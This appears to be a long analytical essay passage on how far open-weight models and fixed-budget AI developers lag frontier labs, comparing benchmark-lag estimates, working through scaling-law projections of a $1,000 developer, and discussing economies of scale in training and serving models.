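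The September update includes an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons for both. It estimated that closed models could handle tasks that take a human expert 8 to 12 hours, and that open-weight models would reach that level about 4.4 months later.

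Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's estimate agrees with Epoch AI's four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's figure depends on its generous rule for what counts as catching up. Mozilla's comes from two fitted curves, which smooth over the wait between releases.

| Reading | What the analysts compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
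| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber ranges | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Fitted trends in time horizon | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Questions about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on release, Progress Index | 64 days |
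| Raschka, December 2026 | The same model 29 days later | 93 days |

### What changes the answer

GLM-5.2's measured lag differs on almost every test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, the main index from Artificial Analysis, while AISI puts it four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven on ranges. No single figure captures its lag, because a developer can be nearly level at one kind of work and far behind at another.

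The longer lags in the table mostly come from specialised tests or long tasks, and the shorter ones from general indexes. This may be because open-weight developers tune their models to well-known public benchmarks. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and that its own estimate may understate the gap as a result. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the same model was four months behind on one set of AISI's tests and almost seven on another.

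The tests that make up an index also change. On 17 July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. By mid-September, Kimi K3 scored 44 and the leader scored 53, so the gap had grown from three points to nine. In the meantime, Anthropic had released a stronger model and Artificial Analysis had switched to a different set of tests, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the wider gap. Raschka used the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

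**Unreleased models.** Developers have working models before they release them, and they never release some models. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier than the public record shows.

Suppose Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally 60 days before it released one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after that release, so it came out 124 days after Anthropic first had such a model. But Moonshot must also have had its model for some time before publishing the weights. If that was 30 days, Moonshot reached this level 94 days after Anthropic did. Unreleased models therefore lengthen the lag between developers only if the closed developer holds its models back longer than the open one does, and outsiders seldom know how long either waits.

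Which dates to compare depends on the question. A customer choosing between products should compare public releases, which gives 64 days in this example. Someone who wants to know how quickly Moonshot repeats Anthropic's work should compare the internal dates, which gives 94 days. AISI is interested in how long defenders have to prepare, which is the time between their first access to the closed model and the date when anyone can download an equivalent. If Anthropic had shared its model with security teams from the start, defenders would have had 124 days.

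### Forecasts of a crossing

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), who founded the AI company Doubleword, estimated on 22 June when the lag on the Intelligence Index would reach zero. The lag had been falling since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the plotted data reached zero on 3 December 2026.

Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the same calculation on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis gave an average lag of just under five months, with an almost flat trend. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lags on most of the other measures had grown moderately. One could use the same company's data to predict either that open-weight models would catch up by Christmas or that they would stay five months behind.

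On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days for the leading open-weight model. This isn't an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index and the tests in the Intelligence Index had changed since June. But Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, so it's hard to argue that the crossing happened.

For the forecast to come true, open-weight developers would have had to make about nine months of frontier progress in five and a half months. In mid-June, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, so drawing level by 3 December meant closing that gap and also matching whatever closed developers achieved in the meantime.

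Mozilla's September figures also imply that open-weight models would eventually overtake closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. Open-weight models therefore gain 1/3.9 = 0.256 of a doubling a month and closed models 1/5.5 = 0.182, so the gap shrinks by about 0.075 of a doubling a month.

To turn this into a date, one has to know how many doublings apart they are now. That depends on which way the 4.4-month lag runs:

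- Read back along the closed curve, to when closed models were at today's open-weight level, it makes the gap 4.4/5.5 = 0.80 doublings, which closes in about 11 months.
- Read forward along the open curve, to when open-weight models reach today's closed level, it makes the gap 4.4/3.9 = 1.13 doublings, which closes in about 15 months.

Mozilla's data ran to 1 September 2026, so the crossing would come in late July or early December 2027. Tom's Hardware describes the lag in the forward sense, which favours the later date. Neither date has arrived, so nobody can test the forecast directly yet.

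There is good reason to doubt this result, though, because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. If the doubling time for open-weight models were 4.5 months instead of 3.9, the crossing would take 20 or 24 months. At 5 months it would take almost four years, and at 5.5 it would never happen. An error of a few weeks in the doubling time therefore matters much more than the choice between the two readings of the lag.

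Extrapolating the same growth rates backwards implies that open-weight models were eight or nine months behind in September 2025. That fits AISI's cyber tests, which showed a gap of six to ten months for most of that year, but not Epoch AI's general index, which showed an average gap of three months up to October 2025. The fast narrowing in Mozilla's fit may therefore hold for long tasks but not for AI models in general.

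Extrapolating the backward reading to 3 December 2026 gives a lag of 3.1 months, almost exactly Raschka's 93 days. This match doesn't mean much, because Raschka's lag was 64 days a month earlier and was still rising by a day every day.

Extending either trend to the point of crossing is also problematic. A developer that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, or train on a stronger model's outputs, but it has less left to copy as it catches up. An open-weight developer that improved faster than the frontier while following it might not keep up that speed once it had to find the next improvement itself.

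**Cycles.** *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap opens and closes in cycles rather than following a single trend. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done and close the gap. Because benchmarks also belong to particular eras, the researchers tested each generation of models on the benchmarks of its own time. They found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

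Mozilla's figures for the average gap in benchmark scores between closed and open-weight models look like such a cycle. Business Standard reports that the gap fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 in August 2024 and almost zero in February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. By mid-2026 it had widened to 3.3 points, after closed developers had pulled ahead again with better reasoning models. Extrapolating the 2024 trend would have put open-weight models well ahead by now.

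The halving is less certain than the cycles. Three eras give only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by taste and popularity. They also measured how long it took to match the *first* closed model of each era. By the time an open-weight model does that, closed developers have usually released something better. Even if the catch-up time keeps halving, it will never reach zero. If catching up took 12 months, then 6, then 3, the next era would still start with a month and a half in which only closed developers had the new capability.

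Raschka's release-day lags didn't fall steadily either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in mid-2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. The best open-weight models were about as far behind on release at the end of this period as at the start. The size of the gap also depends a lot on how it is measured. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 more than four months behind at a time when Mozilla's average gap was close to zero.

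### Why open-weight models say little about small actors

All these figures describe open-weight models, so they don't measure how far small actors lag. A model is open-weight if its developer releases the weights, whatever the developer's size. Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world, and its best open-weight model was much further behind on release than that of Moonshot, a far smaller company.

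Even the smaller developers are large compared with most small actors. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ FLOP to train V4-Pro, roughly a seventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 but almost 100,000 times what the hypothetical fixed-budget developer can buy with $1,000. The lag of open-weight models is therefore useful evidence about compute-poor developers, but not about fixed-budget ones.

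The lags can also mislead small users, because few people have the hardware to run the best open-weight models. The standard version of Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's setup for serving it uses 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its developers call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several linked machines for heavy use.

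A top gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory. It would take 49 of them just to hold Kimi K3's weights. At $2,500 each, the cards alone would cost more than $120,000.

In Mozilla's own chart, the best open-weight model that runs on one server scores 52.6, which is 10 points below the top, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores 40, which is 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. People who have to run a model on their own machine therefore lose more performance to limited hardware than to the lack of access to closed models.

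A model that runs on a single graphics processor may still need one that few people own. Tom's Hardware mentions Inkling-Small as one exception to these heavy requirements. It fits on one Nvidia B300, but that is a data-centre chip, and the model needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, more than five times what the gaming card has.

### What runs on a gaming computer

The best estimate for ordinary hardware is from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that someone with one RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was six months on the Intelligence Index, seven on two collections of exam-style questions, and twelve on the LM Arena website.

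Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this. The lag was almost twice as long there, where visitors ask their own questions, which are harder to prepare for than a published test. This doesn't prove that benchmarks understate the lag, because LM Arena is only one website and its votes also depend on the style and length of answers.

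This estimate is now old. Epoch AI has updated its estimate for open-weight models of any size, but it lists no newer one for consumer hardware among its work on open-weight models up to 29 October 2026. Small models have improved since the old estimate, as Willison's laptop shows, but so has the frontier. Without a new measurement, we don't know whether the lag on a gaming computer is still 6 to 12 months, or whether it has changed in line with the lag of models fifty times too big for the machine.

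Many small users don't need to run a model themselves, because they can rent Kimi K3 from a company that has the hardware, or pay for a closed frontier model and have no lag. For them, open-weight models mainly offer a lower price. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress, so these figures don't show how much it costs to get the same result with each model. But on narrow tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

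The lag on a user's own hardware matters most to people who can't or won't send their work to someone else. A hospital may want to keep its records private, and a criminal may want to avoid a provider's monitoring. If a criminal group can get a rack of data-centre chips, defenders have about as long to prepare as the open-weight lag. If the group has only a gaming computer, defenders have longer, but the last measurement of how much longer is more than a year old.

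## Projecting a fixed budget against a growing one

No leaderboard tracks developers who spend $1,000 on training, so the case that they will catch up rests mainly on a calculation that Gundlach and colleagues published in 2025. It projects that a small developer's models will end up almost as good as the best ones, even though the developer's lag grows every year and frontier developers eventually spend hundreds of thousands of times as much.

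### How the loss gap rises and falls

The calculation uses the scaling law given earlier, L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7. More compute shrinks only the first term, the *removable loss*.

As before, the small developer's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year and the frontier's grows 14-fold, because only the frontier raises its spending. That spending grows 3.57-fold a year, which is the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs divided by the 1.4-fold gain from hardware.

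Suppose both developers start with the same removable loss, R. After t years, the difference between their losses is

gap = R × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The small developer's removable loss falls by 19% a year and the frontier's by 34%. The frontier pulls ahead at first because both start with similar amounts of removable loss and the frontier's falls faster. Later, 34% of the frontier's remaining removable loss is less than 19% of the small developer's, so the gap starts to narrow.

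The gap peaks when both developers are removing the same amount per year. This happens when the small developer's removable loss is ln 14 / ln 3.92 = 1.93 times the frontier's. After t years the ratio between them is 3.57^(0.155t), so the peak comes at

t = ln 1.93 / (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 3.3 years

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula. A developer with more money has a smaller gap at the peak, but the gap takes just as long to peak after the budget stops being enough for a leading model. For a budget like GPT-2's in 2019, the gap peaks in about 2022.

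### The $1,000 developer

The $1,000 developer starts in 2017 with 10²⁰ FLOP and a removable loss of 0.85, which gives these values:

| Year | Small developer's loss | Frontier's loss | Gap | Frontier's spending | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 | $70,000 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 | $580,000 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 | $340 million | 4.8 years |
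| 20 | 1.712 | 1.700 | 0.012 | $110 trillion | 9.6 years |

One way to interpret these losses is through *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. At the peak, the small developer's model has a perplexity of 8.3 and the frontier model has one of 6.8, a difference of 22%. The difference falls to 9% by year 10 and about 1% by year 20.

The arithmetic is correct, but some of the inputs are rough. The price of compute comes from a 2021 analysis of a server, although the projection starts in 2017. If hardware improved 1.4-fold a year in between, $1,000 bought only about a quarter as much compute in 2017, and the peak gap is 0.25 instead of 0.20. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief about the paper, also misprints 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar as "1,017", so anyone repeating the calculation with that number would get a starting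 loss of about 127.

The spending curve is also too low. It implies that a leading training run cost about $46,000 in 2020 and $2.1 million in 2023. Pilz and colleagues cite at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Yet using $100 million for 2023, almost fifty times the curve's figure, raises that year's gap only from 0.17 to 0.20.

### Why the gap can close while the lag grows

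The gap in loss can never be larger than the small developer's removable loss, because even a frontier developer with infinite compute couldn't get below 1.7. By year 10 the small developer is only 0.10 above that floor, and the gap is already 0.09. From then on, the frontier developer can barely extend its lead by spending more, while the small developer keeps approaching the floor.

The frontier moves along the same curve about twice as fast and passes the small developer's year-10 loss of 1.80 in year 5.2. Over the next 4.8 years, its effective compute grows about 340,000-fold, which lowers its loss by 0.09. In year 10, the small developer is therefore 4.8 years behind and has about 340,000 times less effective compute, but its loss is nearly the same as the frontier's. The lag grows by 1 − ln 3.92 / ln 14 = 0.48 years every year.

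Whether a gap of 0.09 is small depends on the metric. The small developer's removable loss is 7 times the frontier's in year 10 and 52 times in year 20, so the frontier keeps pulling away on some metrics, as the distinction between meek and mighty metrics implies.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. They take this increase as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, so the observer could still tell the models apart quite easily after 20 years. A person would need much more text, because the ideal observer sees the probability each model gave to every token.

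To connect loss with ability, they fit an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in scores starts small, becomes large and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the frontier's advantage lasts longer. But the size of the gap on these harder tasks isn't reliable. No model in their data scored above 80%, so they capped the curve there, which means the projected success rate on a task that needs five correct answers can't exceed 0.8⁵, or 33%.

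### A fixed budget for running models

The user who can spend one cent per million tokens does much better than the developer, because the size of the model this user can afford grows ninefold a year. When developers balance model size and data, training compute rises with the square of model size, so a model nine times as large takes 81 times as much training compute. Gundlach and colleagues multiply this by 2.8 to account for better training algorithms, which gives 227-fold growth a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier.

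They acknowledge that this partly counts algorithmic progress twice. Without the extra 2.8, the user still gains on the frontier at 81/14 = 5.8-fold a year. Suppose the best model the user can afford today corresponds to a ten-thousandth of the frontier's training compute. The user would reach the frontier in about 5.2 years, or 3.3 years with the extra factor. (The published formula for the gap subtracts the losses in the wrong order, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.)

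This depends on how fast prices fall. Without the extra factor, the affordable model has to grow more than 3.7-fold (√14) a year for the user to narrow the gap. The ninefold figure is the slowest of several estimates from Epoch AI. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI puts the fall in price at constant performance at more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Exactly tenfold would be only 3.3-fold a year, which is too slow, so the user catches up only if prices fell by well over tenfold in that period.

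The calculation also leaves out the longer reasoning a richer user can pay for. Gundlach and colleagues adopt a hypothesis that inference compute multiplies the effect of training compute. If so, a richer user's extra spending on inference eventually has the same diminishing returns.

### The empirical check

They then look for convergence in data from Artificial Analysis up to May 2025. For each date, they compare the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024 and then shrank quickly, as their calculation for users implies.

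This supports the claim about users more than the claim about developers, because a company with an enormous training budget can sell a cheap model. The price band is also 50 to 100 times higher than the one cent in the theory. And MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so some of the convergence would have happened on any test that has one.

Testing the claim about developers requires knowing how much compute went into each model. The paper had no such data, so it used the number of parameters, or weights, as a rough substitute. It could include only open-weight models, and it called the result "inconclusive", with a gap that seemed constant or growing. A growing gap wouldn't refute the theory, because the paper estimates that models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, so the gap for that size should peak around 2027.

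But parameter count is a poor guide to a developer's budget. Developers can improve a model of the same size by training it on more data each year or distilling it from a larger one. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 may have cost many times more than one from 2023. A proper test would track, year by year, the best model that anyone could train from scratch for a fixed sum.

### The access and performance effects

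Pilz and colleagues approach the same question without assuming a particular scaling law. In their framework, hardware prices determine how much compute a budget buys, and algorithms determine how much performance that compute yields. Improvements in either raise what they call *compute investment efficiency*. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect moves the curve to the left and the performance effect moves it up.

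GPT-3 is an example of the access effect. Two years after GPT-3 was released, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If so, the price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, a little slower than the factor of 3.92 in the calculation above.

They describe three kinds of actor: large investors who advance the frontier, secondary actors with substantial budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little compute. Their graphs contain no measured values, but we can use the loss law to calculate example values. Suppose the three actors' budgets stay fixed at $100 million, $1 million and $1,000. A new capability appears at 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, which corresponds to a loss of about 1.80. The large investor reaches it after 1.7 years, the secondary actor after 5.1 and the individual after 10.1.

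By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has a loss of 1.72. Its lead has shrunk from 0.71 to 0.08, but it is still 8.4 years ahead.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers arises because the two groups ask different questions. Pilz and colleagues' basic case is more favorable to small actors than Gundlach and colleagues', because it assumes that nobody's budget grows. They still conclude that large investors keep their advantage, because they ask who is ahead. Gundlach and colleagues ask how far ahead the leader is in loss, and so conclude that small developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues also accept that rapidly diminishing returns would work much like a ceiling and shrink the lead, but they doubt that most uses of AI are close to a ceiling.

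**Ceilings.** They distinguish technical ceilings from practical ones. At a technical ceiling, a model has learned everything it can about the task from its training data. They note that researchers had found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment. At a practical ceiling, the model could still improve but nobody would benefit, as with the voice-controlled application mentioned earlier. In both cases, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else.

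**Winner-takes-all markets.** Switching costs can protect an early winner. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. An early winner can also use its profits to cut costs or shut out competitors. Pilz and colleagues expect many smaller companies to specialise instead, as some have done in finance, coding and role-play.

They list litigation and the entertainment industry's competition for attention, along with trading, as contests where a small lead can be worth a lot. Evidence that the gap in loss is closing is therefore a poor guide to whether a start-up can survive.

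### Who meets dangerous capabilities first

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large investors' models, because these capabilities probably require high general performance and large investors reach each performance level first. Abilities can also appear suddenly as performance rises, in which case the leader may be the only one with the new ability until costs fall.

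Specialised models are an exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10²⁰ FLOP, the amount the $1,000 developer starts with. Pilz and colleagues think similar biological tools could play a large part in developing bioweapons. Monitoring only the biggest training runs would miss such tools.

If a developer doesn't test its model thoroughly, the public may discover what it can do before the developer does, including people who want to misuse it. If a developer withholds a model it finds too dangerous, falling costs will still let others build one like it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large investors to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find with governments, so that defenders can use the time before those capabilities spread.

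In the example above, the warning is 3.4 years before the secondary actor catches up and 8.4 years before the individual does. If the frontier's spending grows, the frontier reaches each level sooner while the small developer's date stays the same, so the warning gets longer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organisation could gain time for research by investing heavily, but acknowledge that this would also let a small group accumulate power. Another problem is that heavy investment could speed up progress in the hardware and algorithms that everyone shares, in which case the small developer would reach each level sooner too.

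Rules based on raw compute would miss the small developer for a long time. EU rules focus on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, $1,000 won't buy that much compute for 34 years. If better algorithms are also counted, the developer reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of *effective* compute in 8.4 years. Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that regulators may eventually have to consider data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as well as chips.

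### If human text is not the limit

The floor of 1.7 in the loss law represents the unpredictability of human writing. It exists because both developers are training models to predict the same kind of text. Frontier developers now also train models on data that models generate, and by reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and learns from the results. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for such training.

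If the new skills also have a ceiling, small developers could catch up on each of them in turn, but they would have to start over with each new skill. At the growth rates above, if frontier developers found a new field to train in every three or four years, the gap in at least one field would always be near its peak. If the skills have no ceiling, the gap may never close.

Average loss on human text can also hide important differences between models. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and being able to do arithmetic lowers a model's loss by 2 on each of those tokens. That lowers its average loss by only 0.002. The year-20 gap of 0.012 could therefore reflect six such skills.

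A shortage of data would let small developers catch up sooner, unless the leading developers had private data. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality language data could run out by 2026. If it did, extra compute would no longer lower the leaders' loss at the usual rate.

### If progress is not shared equally

The calculation assumes that a developer with a $1,000 budget gets the same 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms as the largest companies. Three of the researchers who made it have since contributed to evidence against this assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many gains appear mainly in large training runs. For very small models, trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, it estimates that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, or 1.35-fold a year.

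If the $1,000 developer gained only that much while the frontier kept its 2.8, the gap would peak at 0.41 and still be 0.30 in year 10. That is probably too pessimistic, because this developer starts with 10,000 times more compute than those very small models. The larger estimates also depend on extrapolating from small experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimates how much capability improves at a fixed amount of training compute, but it didn't have enough data to test whether the rate of improvement depends on scale.

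Hardware gains may not be shared equally either. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own chips and probably pay less for them than their cloud customers do. Secret algorithms have a similar effect, since they help only their owners.

### With current estimates

The 2025 figure for spending has held up well. Epoch AI, in a page updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5-fold. Fogelson and colleagues use slightly lower numbers, 1.36 for hardware and 3.0 for spending, and keep 2.8 for algorithms.

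Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models, but puts growth in effective compute at tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that total implies a twofold gain from algorithms, the bottom of the safety report's range.

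The table applies these estimates to the same $1,000 developer. Unless a row says otherwise, it uses the 2025 figures.

| Assumption | Peak gap | Year of peak | Gap in year 10 | Lag added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 figures | 0.20 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.48 years |
| Fogelson and colleagues' figures | 0.18 | 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 years |
| Algorithms improve 6-fold for everyone | 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 0.37 years |
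| Algorithms improve 2-fold for everyone | 0.25 | 4.1 | 0.15 | 0.55 years |
| Small developer's algorithms improve 1.35-fold | 0.41 | 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.76 years |
| Small developer gains only from hardware | 0.55 | 5.8 | 0.49 | 0.87 years |

The gap eventually shrinks in every row, and the lag always grows. But the gap in year 10 ranges from 0.03 to 0.49, mostly depending on how much algorithmic progress reaches the small developer. Updating the figures for spending and hardware makes little difference.

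The exponent in the loss law matters too. Newer studies, including the one on algorithmic progress, find exponents of about 0.092 to 0.106 instead of 0.155, partly because they use different data and ways of dividing text into tokens. A smaller exponent stretches the whole timetable. With 0.093, everything takes two-thirds longer, so the peak comes after 5.6 years. With the 0.057 from an older scaling law, it comes after nine. (Gundlach and colleagues say about ten.)

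### If spending stops growing

The last row of the $1,000 table can't be a forecast, because no company will spend $110 trillion, about what the world produces in a year, on a training run. If the cost grew 3.57-fold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in the seventeenth year, so spending growth has to slow before then.

Growth in frontier training compute may slow much earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Developers could make up for this by using more chips, but Epoch AI also expects the top companies to take a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.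 The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If frontier training compute grew at that rate instead of fivefold, the small developer's lag would grow by 0.30 years a year instead of 0.48.

Gundlach and colleagues also consider what happens if spending stops growing entirely after five years, and find that this hardly affects the gap in loss. With the original figures, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. The lag would change much more, levelling off at 4.7 years because both developers would improve at the same rate once spending stopped growing.

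This assumes that algorithms keep improving after spending stalls. The study of algorithmic progress suggests that this progress may depend on ever-larger training runs, in which case a halt in spending could hurt small developers too. In the extreme case, where only hardware kept improving, the gap in year 10 would be 0.14, larger than if the frontier had kept spending. The small developer would then need 19 years, instead of 4.7, to reach the level at which the frontier stopped.

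## Estimating what size itself is worth

The projections so far mostly assume that a dollar buys the same progress for a frontier developer as for a small one. Small developers are worse off than those projections imply if a dollar buys more progress in a large organisation, and better off if it buys less because large organisations lose effort to meetings and duplicated work.

A large developer has an economy of scale only if its output grows faster than its spending. If ten times the budget buys only seven times the output, the developer gets less output per dollar as it grows.

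That comparison depends on what counts as output. Training alone has steeply diminishing returns. Under the loss law used above, ten times the compute removes only 30% of the removable loss. Large developers' economies of scale come mostly from what they can do with a model or research result once they have it.

### Spreading the cost of development

Suppose a large company and a small one each spend $300 million developing a model, and each pays $1 per million tokens to run it. The large company sells 1,000 trillion tokens over the model's lifetime and the small one sells 100 trillion. Development then adds $0.30 per million tokens to the large company's costs and $3 to the small company's, for totals of $1.30 and $4 per million tokens.

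The large company could use this advantage to offer a better model instead of a lower price. It could spend $3 billion on development and charge the same $4 as its rival. A customer comparing the two products might not notice that scale contributed to the difference in quality.

*Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's research for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes AI models as having this cost structure. In late 2024, training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it was relatively cheap. Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, since a company can sell one model for copyediting, coding and medical diagnosis. They warn that the market could tip towards a monopoly or a few dominant firms, especially if customers dislike switching.

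The market hadn't tipped when they wrote. By October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and some observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. More recent data also show a lot of competition. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%.

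The OECD also counts how many developers offer the best performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and models usually stayed the best at their price for only a few months. But a developer can qualify with a cheap, fairly weak model, so the count can include companies that aren't at the frontier of capability.

Low prices and many competitors don't rule out economies of scale either. Investors may be covering the losses of competing companies, each hoping that theirs will be one of the few left. And if a model leads for only a few months, its developer has to recover the development cost quickly, which is easier for a company that already has hundreds of millions of users. But a company that loses its lead every few months hasn't shut out its competitors.

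### Serving many users at once

The OECD lists economies of scale in inference as well as in training. One important source is *batching*, which means processing many people's requests together. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. This usually takes much longer than the calculations, so a chip that serves one person spends most of its time waiting. With batching, the chip can use each reading of the weights for every request in the group.

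Suppose a chip has to read 40 gigabytes of weights per token and can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. It produces 100 tokens a second for a single user. If the chip costs $4 an hour, a million tokens cost about $11. With 100 users in the batch, the chip produces up to 10,000 tokens a second, and the cost falls to about 11 cents.

The saving ends when the chip has no spare calculating power or no spare memory for the users' conversations. The operator must then add another chip, and the next batch costs as much per token as the last. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and different requests need different weights. The operator of such a model needs more simultaneous users to get the full saving, and often has to spread their requests over dozens of linked chips.

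Even so, a hosting company can probably get most of the saving long before it is as big as OpenAI. Batching gives the hosting company a large advantage over someone who runs a model on a gaming computer, but it gives OpenAI a much smaller advantage over Zhipu AI. The person with the gaming computer can share in the saving by renting a model from the hosting company.

A large operator may still keep its chips busier, for instance because it has customers in more time zones. A chip that is idle half the time costs twice as much per token as one that is always in use.

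**User data.** A company with more users collects more examples of what people ask for and where its models fail. Both INET and the OECD describe a feedback loop in which better models attract more users, whose data improve the models. Neither estimates how large the effect is. The loop probably has diminishing returns, since a developer learns less from the ten-millionth request for help with a cover letter than from one of the first thousand. Data from rare, difficult work may stay valuable for longer, and a company with more customers will see more of it.

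### The tenfold compute gap

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether compute-poor developers can make up for having a tenth of a frontier company's compute. Copying frontier methods or training on the outputs of frontier models mainly helps them catch up. To overtake the frontier, they would have to find better methods and data faster than their rivals do.

Epoch AI doubts that compute-poor developers can do this, partly because research itself needs compute. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, including tests of whether a new method still works in larger models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy some of what others have learned.

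Experiments can produce an economy of scale because a company can use a result as often as it likes. If it costs $20 million to establish that a new method saves 5% of compute, a company with a $5 billion compute budget saves $250 million. One with a $500 million budget saves $25 million and comes out only $5 million ahead, while one with a $100 million budget would lose $15 million.

This assumes that the test costs each company the same. A company with little compute that trains smaller models may need only a smaller test. If the cost of testing rises in proportion to the size of the final model, both companies can test about the same number of ideas for the same share of their budgets. The large company's advantage is therefore greatest when a cheap test reliably shows whether an idea will work in an expensive model.

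**Pay.** Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much. A bigger salary budget is just more resources, but getting more value from the same researcher can be an economy of scale. A researcher who makes compute 1% more productive is worth $50 million a year to a company that spends $5 billion on compute, but only $5 million to one that spends $500 million.

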